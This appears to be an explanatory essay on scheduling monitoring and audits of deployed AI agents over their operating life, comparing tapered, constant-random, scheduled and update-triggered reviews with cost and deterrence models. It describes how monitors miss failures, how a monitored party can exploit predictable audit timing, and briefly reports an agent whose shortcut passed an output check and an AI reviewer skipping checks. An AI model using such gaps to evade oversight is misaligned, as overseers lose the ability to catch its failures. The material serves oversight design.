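# How monitoring and audit effort for deployed AI agents should change over their operating life

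## Agents, overseers, costs and the schedules compared

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, with little or no approval of individual steps. An agent that receives a refund request can look up the order, read the shop's returns policy and send the money, whereas a chatbot would write a reply. Firms already use agents to interview job candidates, and biologists are trying them out on laboratory data. The overseer is the person or organisation that deploys an agent, decides how much of its work to check and bears the losses from its failures. The overseer must also decide whether a good first year is a reason to check less in the second.

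Employers, shareholders and clients have long faced the same decision about people, and economists study it as the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hands work to another whose goals may differ and who knows more than the principal about how the work went. Economists call the second party "the agent", but the term used here is "monitored party", to avoid confusion with AI agents. Agency costs are the losses from the difference in goals plus the expense of supervision. A monitored party who expects nobody to look may take less care, a problem called moral hazard.

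Principals can rarely watch everything an agent does, though doing so would remove most of the difficulty. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives two reasons: complete information is too expensive, or the principal lacks the skills to gather it, which is why they delegated the work. The first reason is stronger for AI agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Kolt also points to a difference between AI agents and people. A chief executive who profits at the shareholders' expense has a motive for it, whereas a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case more often lacks competence. The prospect of an audit can deter self-interested behavior, but it cannot make an agent more competent.

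### What makes up an operating life

An agent is built around a language model, which interprets the request and chooses the next action. The overseer gives the model written instructions, tools, a memory of earlier work and a set of permissions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) represents an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ is the state the deployer controls (persona, memory, standing rules) and P is the interaction protocol, such as the task specification and prompt format. A survey of engineering practice, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), counts tools, permissions and approval policies as parts of a release too. On that view, a shop that raises its agent's refund limit from $50 to $500 has released a new version, even though the model is the same.

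Any of these parts can change while the product keeps its name. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server and swaps its model, yet its user still regards it as the same agent. Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1, is a well-documented commercial case. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) reconstructed Zara's change log from late March to the end of August 2026 and found three updates that altered its behaviour in production. The 12 April update brought a new voice model and a large rewrite of the instructions, the 16 July update brought the next voice model, and the 29 July update brought about two months of accumulated development work.

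A log of this kind is incomplete. Micro1 ran its models under fixed version names, but the vendor can alter what it serves under a fixed name, and changes to settings kept outside the code repository leave no entry. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues more generally that an institution's ordinary change-control procedures miss a provider's new model version because the change happens outside the institution. Tools can change as well. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a production system in which a data source silently began to return 0.75 instead of 75, and an automated monitor detected the odd values. A refund agent with the same fault might send a customer less than one per cent of the price. The number and kind of users also change, and Zara's weekly volume nearly doubled between March and September.

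### Four clocks

"Later in the agent's life" has at least four meanings. It can refer to calendar age, the number of tasks done, the point reached within a single session, or the time since the last update. On 1 August 2026, Zara had been in service for at least eighteen weeks and had conducted more than half a million interviews, based on Zhang and Esposito's lowest weekly figure. Its latest update was three days old, and each candidate's call started a new session.

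Calendar age tracks changes in the agent's surroundings, such as new policies, new customers and new kinds of fraud. The number of completed tasks determines how much evidence the overseer could have gathered. The two increase together when the workload is steady, but a rule that relaxes checking after 10,000 clean tasks takes effect after ten weeks at 1,000 tasks a week and after five weeks if the volume doubles. Session length matters because errors can build up within a task: an agent that misreads a file early on may carry the mistake through everything that follows. This clock restarts with every task, so an agent in its first week can already be far into a long session. The fourth clock, time since the last update, restarts with each update. An update also casts doubt on the agent's earlier record, because that record belongs to a somewhat different combination of parts. A proposal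 to check less "as time goes on" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which clock it uses.

### Monitoring, audits and their costs

Monitoring is continuous observation of an agent's actions. It is usually automated and often done by a judge model, an AI model that grades or flags another model's work. An audit is a costly, close examination of one chosen piece of work. Usage in the field is looser. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applies "monitoring" to any measurement after deployment and records a workshop participant asking how it differs from an audit.

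Tracing an agent's steps can catch faults that a check of its output would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent in a computational biology laboratory that was asked to compute the average speed of each fruit fly in an experiment and then average across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent them all. Because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the fault only when they traced the steps.

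The cost of monitoring depends on how much text the judge model reads and writes and how often it runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the price per token (a word or part of one) varies about tenfold between model tiers. Monitoring also causes delay when the agent must wait for a verdict before it acts. In the tests reported in *AgentForesight* (2026), a small model on a local machine took about one second per check, while the strongest commercial model in the comparison took nearly 26 seconds and cost about $3 per thousand checks. That price is trivial, but a 26-second pause before each action would ruin a live conversation.

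False alarms often cost more than the computing, because someone has to investigate each one. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports that several models miss fewer failures than others but raise more false alarms. An overseer can save money by having the judge model inspect only the actions that a simpler filter flags. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), inspecting every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Selective inspection caught 72.8%, wrongly flagged 5.9%, and used 69% fewer tokens.

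The main resource an audit uses is people's time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents and produced a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words, which takes around half an hour to read. AI can do some of this work cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the average price of an AI-run audit at about $0.60, although those audits checked test questions and their answer keys, which are easier to examine than a customer's case. Human reviewers' findings also arrive late. At micro1, reviewers typically signed off their scores about seven days after the interview, and in that week Zara conducted tens of thousands more interviews.

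### A running example

Suppose that an online shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week. An audit of one request costs $2, which buys about four minutes of a reviewer paid $30 an hour. A failure that nobody detects costs $200. If a given task has probability *p* of having failed, an audit of it saves $200 × *p* on average, so the audit pays for itself when

$200 × *p* > $2, that is, when *p* > 1%.

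The break-even probability of failure is the cost of an audit divided by the cost of an undetected failure. It would be 0.3% if an audit cost $0.60, and 7.5% if a case took half an hour to read at the same wage. This assumes that an audit finds every failure in time to undo the harm. If audits found only four failures in five, a $2 audit would break even at 1.25%. A finding that leads engineers to repair the agent also prevents later failures, so a $2 audit can then be worthwhile at a lower probability.

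If the failure rate were constant and the overseer knew it, the overseer would not need a schedule. At a rate of 3%, auditing everything costs $2,000 a week and prevents $6,000 of losses. At 0.2%, the same audits prevent only $400 of losses, so the overseer should audit nothing.

Monitoring improves on this all-or-nothing choice by selecting which tasks to audit. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of tasks and the monitor has the error rates of the inspect-everything method. It flags about 8 of the 10 weekly failures, along with about 117 sound refunds. The chance of failure is about 6.5% among the flagged tasks, well above break-even, and about 0.2% among the rest, well below it. The overseer spends $250 a week on audits instead of $2,000 and still averts about $1,630 of losses. Selective inspection does nearly as well, with $131 spent and about $1,460 averted. Both results depend on error rates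 from a benchmark in which more than half the runs were unsafe, and refunds may be harder or easier to judge.

On these figures, auditing an unflagged task loses money if the audit's only use is to catch a failure in that task. Such audits can still be worthwhile because they show whether the failure rate has risen and whether the monitor has begun to miss failures. Much of the disagreement over schedules is about when to gather that information.

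### The schedules

The table lists four candidate audit plans for the refund agent's first year. Each has the same budget of 5,200 audits, or $10,400, so the plans differ only in when the audits take place.

| Schedule | What sets the timing | A first-year plan for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Taper | Time in service or length of clean record | All 1,000 tasks in each of the first three weeks, then about 45 a week |
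| Constant hazard | Chance alone, at a fixed rate | Every task has a 10% chance of audit, all year |
| Scheduled review | A date fixed in advance | 400 tasks every four weeks |
| Review triggered by a change | An update to the model, instructions, tools or permissions | 650 tasks after each of eight changes |

Under a taper, the overseer audits a new agent most, because its behavior is still unknown, and audits it less as it builds a good record. In the table's version, the rate never falls below an audit floor of 45 audits a week, however good the record. Under constant hazard, an audit is equally likely at every moment, so neither a clean year nor an audit five minutes ago changes the chance that the next task is audited.

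Scheduled reviews suit overseers who need comparable readings at known dates. They can derive the interval from an estimate of how fast the agent's behaviour drifts, as Zhang and Esposito do. Reviews triggered by a change range from light to severe. Some teams test a new version offline and then release it to a growing share of users. *Recursive Governance* proposes that the overseer suspend the agent as soon as the provider releases a new model version, and reinstate it only after fresh validation. Reviews of this kind miss any change that nobody notices.

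Overseers can combine the schedules, for instance by adding a triggered review to a low constant rate, but they have no agreed practice to follow. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, which had more than 250 participants in 2025, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The workshops left open how often to monitor and whether to do so by the calendar or in response to events.

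The choice between the plans depends on how the agent's behaviour changes, whether it responds to monitoring, whether reviewers stay attentive, and what the budget can detect. A taper suits failures that cluster in the first weeks, whereas triggered reviews are better for failures that arrive with updates, which may come when a tapered schedule is auditing least. Unpredictable timing is much more valuable against an agent that would exploit a predictable gap than against one that errs in the same way whether or not anyone looks. Three weeks of reading 1,000 mostly sound refunds may make a reviewer less attentive, in which case the taper's heavy early auditing would catch fewer failures than the number of audits suggests. At a failure rate of 1%, the constant-hazard plan's hundred audits a week find one failure on average, or two if the rate doubles.

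## The case for checking heavily at first and relaxing with the record

When the shop first switches on its refund agent, the overseer does not know how often it fails. An audit in the first week may catch a failure before it costs $200, and it also helps the overseer estimate the failure rate, on which every later decision about auditing depends. Each audit improves that estimate less as the record grows. The tenth can change it a good deal but the ten-thousandth hardly changes it, though both cost $2. An overseer who weighs the benefit of an audit against its price will therefore audit most while the agent is new, which is the main argument for a taper.

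### How a clean record lowers the estimate

Suppose that the vendor's tests and some experience with similar agents lead the overseer to expect a failure in about one refund in ten, without much confidence in the figure. Statisticians often write such a guess as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible failure rates whose two parameters work like counts of past failures and past successes. Beta(1, 9) describes an overseer who feels about as sure as if ten refunds had gone by and one had failed. Each failure that an audit finds adds one to the first count, and each clean audit adds one to the second. The expected failure rate is the first count divided by the total, so after *n* clean audits it is

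1 / (10 + *n*).

The first clean audit lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.1%. The ninetieth brings it to 1%, the break-even point, and the next lowers it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. At 1,000 refunds a week, an overseer who audits every refund completes ninety audits within a day.

On this prior, only one agent in eleven would produce 90 clean refunds in a row. With *k* failures among *n* audits, the estimated failure rate is (1 + *k*)/(10 + *n*), so each failure adds 100 to the number of audits needed to reach 1%. An agent that fails in a tenth of its tasks will never reach 1%, because after 1,000 audits the overseer has found about 100 failures and still expects a rate of 10%. The starting guess matters as much as the record. An overseer who began with the same 10% but held it ten times as firmly, as Beta(10, 90), would need 900 clean audits to reach 1%.

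A short-sighted overseer, who counts only the failure each audit might catch, stops after 90 clean audits. At that point there is still a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 1%, and if it is, stopping loses money on every later refund. A forward-looking overseer takes that possibility into account and keeps auditing for a while. After 150 clean audits, with 1,000 refunds still to come, the estimated failure rate is 1/160, or about 0.6%, so one more audit saves $1.25 on average, 75 cents less than it costs. But the audit also has a 1-in-160 chance of finding a failure. That would roughly double the estimate to 1.24%, and auditing each of the next 1,000 refunds would then save 48 cents more than it cost, or about $485 in total. A 1-in-160 chance of saving $485 is worth about $3, four times the 75 cents lost on the audit itself.

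The more work the agent has ahead of it, the longer it is worth continuing to audit it. If the shop meant to retire the agent next week, the overseer would have little reason to study it, but another year of handling refunds would justify much more auditing.

Under the example taper in the earlier table, the overseer audits all 3,000 refunds in the first three weeks. That is far more than the learning argument requires for an agent whose first few hundred audits are clean. The extra audits are easier to defend if failures cluster in unusual cases, such as foreign-currency refunds, that the first few hundred requests may not include. They add least for an agent that fails in about 1% of tasks, which is close to break-even. The overseer would need a great many audits to tell which side of break-even the agent is on, and the answer would matter little because auditing it costs nearly the same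 as leaving it alone.

### The cost of misplaced trust

Wrongly trusting an agent can cost more than wrongly distrusting one. If the overseer stops auditing an agent that fails in 10% of refunds, the shop loses $18 more per refund than if it audited them all. If the overseer keeps auditing an agent that never fails, the shop wastes at most $2 per refund.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) finds a similar asymmetry when the overseer chooses how long to look at each piece of work. Lijo models a worker who checks AI-written drafts. If a draft contains an error, the worker has the same chance of finding it in every minute of looking and takes κ minutes on average. In one example, κ is 5 minutes, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if found, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. The best policy is to keep looking until the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to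 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

Now suppose that the worker believes the error rate to be a tenth of what it is. The worker stops 11.5 minutes too early on each draft and lets through ten times as many errors, 8.5% instead of 0.85%. The additional errors cost 45 minutes a draft on average, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who believes the error rate to be ten times what it is spends 11.5 minutes too long, recovers 4.5 of them because fewer errors get through, and loses 7. In general, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* loses

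κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*),

which is 6.7κ for *m* = 10 and 1.4κ for *m* = 1/10. Excess trust is nearly five times as expensive.

The ratio holds only while the true error rate is high, above 8.5% in this example. Below 0.85%, the right amount of checking is none, so a worker who trusts the drafts too much loses nothing and a suspicious one wastes time. The asymmetry therefore favours heavy checking while a high failure rate remains plausible, usually early in the agent's life. It does not support checking as heavily after a long clean record. An overseer who insists on 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, rather than a favourable bet, would still need about 300 clean audits. The exact figures also depend on the assumption about search times. For other search patterns, Lijo shows only that an over-trusting worker checks no more than a well-informed one and catches no more errors.

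Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked 40 short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained one planted error. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo gave it a rate of 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and passed nine briefs with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped, and the reviewer still passed seven.

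If the error rate had really been 3%, the reviewer would have been right to skip the lookups, because a full check was worthwhile only above 4.5%. Its arithmetic was correct, but the error rate it used was false. This was one model, with planted errors and with costs written into its instructions, so the result is not evidence about human reviewers. It is a reason for caution when an overseer shows an automated reviewer last quarter's failure rate and lets it decide how thoroughly to check.

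### Monitoring that grows rarer and more precise

A taper can also be the best schedule when the overseer has nothing to learn. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2023) considers an employer who cannot see whether a worker is making an effort. The wage is fixed, effort is unpleasant, and the only sanction is dismissal. The employer commits in advance to a plan for what evidence to gather at each moment and whether to keep the worker.

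The frequency and precision of the evidence both matter. Frequency, λ, is the rate at which a signal can arrive. Precision, *L*, is, for bad news, how many times more likely the signal is when the worker is idle than when the worker is working. More precise signals take more effort to get. A school that wants to know whether a teacher prepares lessons can note what time the teacher arrives, which takes little effort but is weak evidence, or send someone to sit in on a class.

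Wong proves that the best plan is to watch for bad news that arrives at random moments and to dismiss the worker the first time it comes. As long as none comes, the signals grow rarer and more precise. The reason for the falling frequency is visible in the condition that keeps the worker honest. With *W* for what the worker would lose by dismissal, *k* for the cost of effort and *r* for the rate at which both sides discount the future, the plan must satisfy

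λ(*L* − 1)*W* = *rk*.

The left side is the expected penalty for idling and the right side is the gain from it. If the job becomes twice as valuable to the worker and precision stays the same, the employer needs to check only half as often. The employer therefore makes the job more valuable over time by placing most of the risk of dismissal at the start and offering security later. Wong shows that this improves on any constant schedule. Checking slightly more often for a short time adds almost nothing to the cost of monitoring, and the worker's greater security afterwards lets the employer check less often.

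Precision rises because of what Wong calls information exposure. When the worker has a lot to lose, he learns a lot about his prospects from whether a signal arrives, and knowing where he stands gives him more ways to time his idleness. The employer has to pay to make these unprofitable, and so spends more on precision. Signals become rarer but more expensive, and total spending on monitoring eventually rises. An overseer who took Wong's result as advice would make audits rarer and more thorough after a good first year, rather than simply cutting the budget. In the example taper, the $90 a week spent on the remaining 45 quick audits could instead pay for six half-hour readings of a whole case.

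In this version of the model, the schedule relaxes gradually and has no trial period. If the employer does not require effort throughout the job, Wong shows that the best plan includes a trial of fixed length and the possibility of tenure, which in the model means permanent idleness without monitoring. The employer accepts the later idleness because the prospect of it motivates effort beforehand. Wong finds two main cases numerically. When the costs of effort and monitoring are both high, the employer watches for bad news during the trial and grants tenure at the end if none has arrived. When both costs are low, the trial is followed by monitoring at a constant rate for both bad news, which ends the job, and good news, which brings tenure.

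Little of this applies to the refund agent. In the main model, the plan makes working worthwhile, so the worker always works. Every dismissal is therefore a false alarm, and a clean record is no evidence of ability. Monitoring relaxes because the worker has more to lose. An agent that places no value on staying in service has a *W* of zero, so no frequency of checking will satisfy the condition. Rewarding compliance with lighter audits also requires a monitored party with something at stake. The learning argument doesn't depend on such incentives, so it applies to an agent that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

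Evidence from human employment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Wong notes that workers are less likely to be dismissed the longer they have been in a job, as the model predicts, but theories in which employers gradually learn how well a worker fits the job predict the same pattern. Wong lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

### Rules that follow the record

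Reducing checks on a fixed schedule relaxes them as quickly for a bad agent as for a good one. Factories have long used rules that adjust inspection to what the inspector finds. Harold Dodge published the best known of these in 1943. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector examines every unit until *i* in a row are free of defects, then examines only a fraction *f*. If a sampled unit is defective, the inspector goes back to examining every unit. According to *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes*, the purpose is to keep the share of defective items in the line's output low.

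Applied to the refund agent with *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%, the rule gives two alternating phases. If the agent fails in a share *p* of refunds, the full-auditing phase lasts on average

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)^*i*)

refunds, and the sampling phase lasts 1/(*fp*). At a failure rate of 1% these come to about 65 and 1,000. The overseer audits all of the 65 and a tenth of the 1,000, which is 165 out of 1,065, or 15.5%. Combining the two expressions gives the long-run share for any failure rate:

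share audited = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*).

| Failure rate | Share of refunds audited | Failures a week that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10.9% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 15.5% | 8.4 |
| 5% | 59.1% | 20.5 |
| 10% | 95.6% | 4.4 |

The overseer does not need to know or guess the failure rate beforehand, because the agent's own failures set the audit rate. An agent that fails often stays under almost complete inspection. The rule performs worst on moderately bad agents, which complete 50 clean refunds in a row often enough to be moved to sampling. The worst constant failure rate is about 4%, at which about 2.2% of all refunds are failures that nobody catches. Quality engineers call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. The formula describes a long-run average, but in simulations Mayureesawan found it a very good approximation for production runs of 2,000 items or more, which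 the shop's agent reaches in two weeks.

Dodge's rule also differs from the Beta calculation in that auditing never stops. For an agent that fails in 0.2% of refunds, the overseer still performs about 109 audits a week, which cost $219 and prevent $44 of losses. If the failure rate could never change, most of that money would be wasted.

### Promotion and demotion for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents apply the same principle to permissions as well as audits. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets an agent's level of autonomy separately for each skill, so a refund agent could act alone on lost parcels but still need approval for disputed charges. On a new skill, the agent only observes. At the next level it drafts work, and a person reviews every piece before it takes effect. It then produces work that a person must approve, and at the top level it acts alone under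 continuous monitoring, with a person stepping in only for exceptions.

Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. Weber and Taneja compute it over successive blocks of outputs. The agent moves up a level if

- the rate in the latest block is lower than it was three blocks earlier;
- the rate is also below a fixed ceiling;
- enough outputs pass an automated quality score, where the overseer has a validated one; and
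- a person authorises the promotion.

Demotion is designed to be easier than promotion. The system moves a skill down automatically when the correction rate rises above a set threshold or when the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To move back up, the agent must pass the whole test again and get a new authorisation. In Dodge's plan, a single failure brings back full inspection. Weber and Taneja use a rate instead so that ordinary noise does not move the agent up and down between levels, but this makes their system slower to react.

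Because the correction rate must have fallen, an agent that needed no corrections in any block could never qualify. An agent whose performance is steady can also meet this requirement by luck. If each block holds 200 refunds and a reviewer corrects 1% of them on average, the latest block will show fewer corrections than the one three blocks earlier about 40% of the time. The fixed ceiling is the more useful test, and under the framework the overseer has to decide where to set it. Weber and Taneja also acknowledge that corrections can become rare because the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, and they recommend planting known errors from time to time.

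Nobody has yet tested these rules for promotion and demotion. Weber and Taneja's pilot tested a different part of their system, its recovery when requests move to a new topic. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and an AI model judged the answers. The average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topic changed, and it returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another method of producing answers. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and no agent in the pilot gained or lost a level of autonomy.

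The idea still has wide support. The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety met in Singapore in May 2026, and the consensus document that followed, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, endorsed "graduated autonomy". Under this approach, overseers may relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, and developers should use performance data to decide when. The recommendation is more about approval before an action than audits afterwards, but the reasoning is the same. It doesn't include a threshold, a required length of record or a trial of the policy. The document's research priorities include how oversight changes after deployment and which practices hold up in real use.

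In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) likewise propose four stages from assistance to full autonomy, modeled on self-driving cars, and would reduce human oversight only after measurable improvement. Their stages are conceptual too. Among the rules that adjust checking to the record, only Dodge's has a long history of use, and it was used on production lines.

### When the agent changes

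A production line can hold the same defect rate for a long time. Quality engineers call such a process "in statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as a constant probability that each item is defective, independently of the others. The Beta calculation needs the same condition, since it gives an audit from the agent's first day as much weight as one from yesterday. The main objection to relaxing is that a deployed agent can violate this condition overnight when its vendor changes the model, and an overseer who has stopped auditing by then can't find out from the record.

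Dodge assumed statistical control when he worked out the limit on defects that get through. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but the two limits can differ greatly. Suppose a refund agent works perfectly whenever the overseer audits everything and fails on every refund during the sampling phase. If the overseer audits one refund in ten at random, the first audit comes on average at the tenth refund, after nine undetected failures. Full auditing then resumes, the agent produces 50 clean refunds, and the cycle repeats. Nine refunds in every 60, or 15%, are undetected failures, compared with at most 2.2% when the failure rate is constant. Random sampling still ends each run of failures quickly, and without it there would be no limit on how many go undetected.

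Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, analyse the problem with a hidden state that switches between low risk and high risk at random times. Failures occur only in the high-risk state. The overseer sees a failure only while monitoring, and one sighting proves that the state is high-risk. Otherwise the overseer holds a belief *b*, the probability that the state is currently high-risk. In slightly simplified notation, the belief changes between detections at the rate

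*u*(1 − *b*) − *vb* − φ*ab*(1 − *b*).

Here *u* is the rate of switching from low to high risk, *v* is the rate of switching back, φ is the rate of failures in the high-risk state, and *a* is the intensity of monitoring. The first two terms move the overseer's belief towards its long-run average when there is no monitoring. The last term is the reassurance the overseer gets from monitoring and finding no failures, and it is zero when *a* is zero.

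If the state never switches, only the last term remains. A long clean record then pushes the belief towards zero, and the overseer eventually stops monitoring for good, much as in the Beta example. If the state can switch, no clean record is long enough to justify stopping for good. Once monitoring stops, the belief drifts back up on its own, and the overseer is in what Che and colleagues call an "inferential blind spot". Targeted inspection has the same weakness. New York City linked municipal records to predict which dwellings had illegal and dangerous conversions, and the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. But a city that inspects only the buildings it predicts are dangerous collects no new data on the rest.

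Che and colleagues compare an overseer who ignores the record with one who updates on it but counts only the immediate benefit of each check. In the long run, the second overseer does no better than the first. The simple taper has the same problem, because stopping after 90 clean audits is this short-sighted rule. The best policy also values the information from each check. Once the estimated risk of a violation falls to a certain threshold, the overseer cuts monitoring to a partial level, where clean checks lower the estimate just enough to offset its upward drift. This level is an audit floor, and the overseer stays there until a failure turns up. Because the overseer needs the information, the people being monitored have reason to believe that checks will continue, which deters some violations. This deterrent effect disappears if they can see the same detection records.

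The size of the floor depends on how often the agent goes wrong and what it costs to find out late. Suppose that the refund agent is normally reliable but develops one new fault a year, which lasts until an audit finds a failure and engineers repair the cause. If the overseer audits *A* of the 1,000 weekly refunds at random, then on average 1,000/*A* failures occur before an audit hits one. This is true whether the fault affects one refund in 20 or one in 200, because a rarer failure takes longer to find but does less damage each week. At $200 a failure, the fault costs about $200,000/*A*. The audits themselves cost $2 × 52 × *A* over the year, so the overseer wants the smallest value of

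104*A* + 200,000/*A*,

and finds it at about 44 audits a week. That is almost the floor of 45 in the example taper. The total comes to roughly $9,100 a year, half of it for audits and half for the failures that occur before one is caught. Without a floor, the same fault would cost more than that if it caused upwards of 46 failures before somebody noticed. Where customers complain promptly, as they might about a missing refund, the floor is harder to justify. Few will complain about a refund that is too generous.

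A floor is useful only if the overseer acts on what it finds, and automatic demotion ensures that this doesn't depend on people who may be reluctant to reverse a promotion. Under Dodge's rule, if the agent's failure rate jumps from 1% to 5% during the sampling phase, the agent handles about 200 refunds over a day and a half before an audit finds a failure and full auditing returns. Demotion also depends on the floor. At Weber and Taneja's top level, a person looks only at exceptions, so the correction rate can stay near zero because nobody is correcting anything. It will never cross the threshold for demotion unless automated monitoring or a random sample finds failures.

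Together the floor and demotion answer the objection for an agent that changes occasionally, but more frequent changes require more auditing. In the refund example, the best floor grows with the square root of the number of new faults, from 44 audits a week with one fault a year to 88 with four and 98 with five. The budget in the earlier comparison allows an average of 100 audits a week, so five faults a year would leave almost nothing for a heavier start, and the taper would become a constant rate. Zara's three updates in about five months were more frequent than five a year, though an update that changes behaviour need not introduce a fault.

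## The case for a constant, unpredictable audit rate

The calculations behind the taper assume that audits measure the failure rate without changing it, but people often behave differently when they expect a check. Suppose the shop hands its refunds to an outside contractor, whose staff could save time by approving requests unread. If they read the requests only because somebody may check, they would have the same clean record as a conscientious contractor's staff, so the overseer cannot infer from that record what they would do if the audits stopped.

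### The audit rate that deters

Let *g* be what the contractor gains by approving a refund unread when nobody audits it, and *P* what the contractor loses when an audit finds out. If the overseer audits each refund with probability *a*, cutting the corner is worth

(1 − *a*)*g* − *aP*

on average. The contractor has no reason to do it when this is zero or less, which requires

*a* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *P*).

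With a gain of $1 and a penalty of $19, the overseer must audit 5% of refunds. At 1,000 refunds a week, that means 50 audits, which cost $100. If audits detected only 80% of unread approvals, the overseer would have to audit 6.25% of refunds.

The formula does not depend on how long the contractor's record has been clean. After three clean years, the contractor still gains $1 by skipping a refund request and loses $19 if caught. If the overseer halves the audit rate to 2.5% as a sign of trust, skipping earns the contractor an average of 50 cents per request, or $500 a week if the contractor skips them all.

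The required rate also has to hold for every refund at the moment the contractor handles it. Fifty audits every Monday morning would cover 5% of the week's work, but the contractor could safely stop reading on Monday afternoon. The auditor can work at any time, as long as the contractor cannot tell which refunds the auditor will pick. A scheduled review of 400 refunds every four weeks deters as well as a constant 10% rate if the reviewers draw the 400 at random from all 4,000 in the log and the penalty is just as heavy when it comes a few weeks late. The review deters much less if the reviewers watch the contractor at work on an announced day.

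An overseer who cannot afford the required audit rate has a reason to make audits somewhat predictable. If the overseer can afford only 25 audits a week, spreading them over 1,000 refunds gives a rate of 2.5%, which deters nothing. If the overseer instead announces that all 25 will fall on refunds with even order numbers, the rate on those 500 is 5%, which is enough to make the contractor read them. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) credits Lazear (2006) with the general result that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise.

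### Auditing that rises with the stakes

A good record usually brings wider permissions, which make violations more profitable. Suppose that after a good year the shop lets the contractor handle larger refunds. These take longer to check, so approving one unread now saves $4. With the penalty still at $19, the required audit rate rises from 5% to 4/23, or about 17%, and the overseer needs 174 audits a week instead of 50. A taper would reduce auditing just when deterring violations requires more than three times as much. To keep the rate at 5%, the overseer would have to raise the penalty to $76.

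Higher stakes also justify more auditing even if the agent does not respond to incentives. If an undetected failure costs $200 and an AI agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5% over its first year, the average saving from an audit falls from $4 to $1, and audits no longer pay for themselves. But if the shop has meanwhile raised the refund limit so that a failure costs $2,000, the saving is $10. The promotion schemes for AI agents described earlier widen autonomy as corrections become rarer, so an overseer who follows one should expect the lower failure rate to reduce the value of an audit and the higher stakes to increase it.

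The overseer can reserve the highest audit rate for the work with the highest stakes. If only 100 of the 1,000 weekly refunds are large, auditing those at 17% and the rest at 5% takes about 62 audits a week. The contractor may know both rates, because any refund in either class could still be audited. A constant rate here means one that stays the same over time for work with the same stakes.

### Effort with lasting effects

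The formula treats each refund as a separate decision, but many kinds of effort have lasting effects. For example, a contractor who trains new staff properly improves the quality of refunds for months. Varas and colleagues study how to time inspections when effort is hidden and its effects persist.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low, and only an inspection reveals which. Quality is redrawn at unpredictable moments, λ times a year on average, and the probability that it comes out high equals the firm's effort at that moment. Maximum effort is below one, so even a firm that does its best sometimes has low quality. Each unit of effort costs the firm *k* per year. The firm's income is proportional to its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that its quality is high. Inspections are costly to the overseer, and their results are public. The overseer wants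 the firm to make full effort at all times. It announces the whole inspection policy at the start and cannot impose fines.

The condition for full effort takes three steps to derive.

- An inspection sends the firm's reputation to 1 if quality is high and to 0 if it is low. This gap closes at rate λ as new draws make the old result obsolete. If the firm discounts the future at rate *r*, being found in the high state instead of the low one is worth 1/(*r* + λ).
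- One more unit of effort, kept up for a short time d*t*, raises the chance of high quality by λd*t*. The benefit counts only if it survives until the next inspection, at time *T*. Survival and discounting together multiply it by e^(−(*r* + λ)(*T* − *t*)).
- The expected gain must cover the cost of effort, *k*d*t*.

The firm therefore makes full effort if, at every moment *t*,

E[e^(−(*r* + λ)(*T* − *t*))] ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r* + λ)/λ.

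The left side measures how close the next inspection is. It is 1 when the inspector is at the door and near 0 when the next visit is many years off. Varas and colleagues illustrate the model with λ = 1, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2, which make *q* equal to 0.22. With inspections at fixed dates, the interval can then be no longer than about 1.38 years. With inspections at a constant random rate *m*, the left side is *m*/(*m* + *r* + λ), so the lowest sufficient rate is

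*m* = (*r* + λ)*q*/(1 − *q*),

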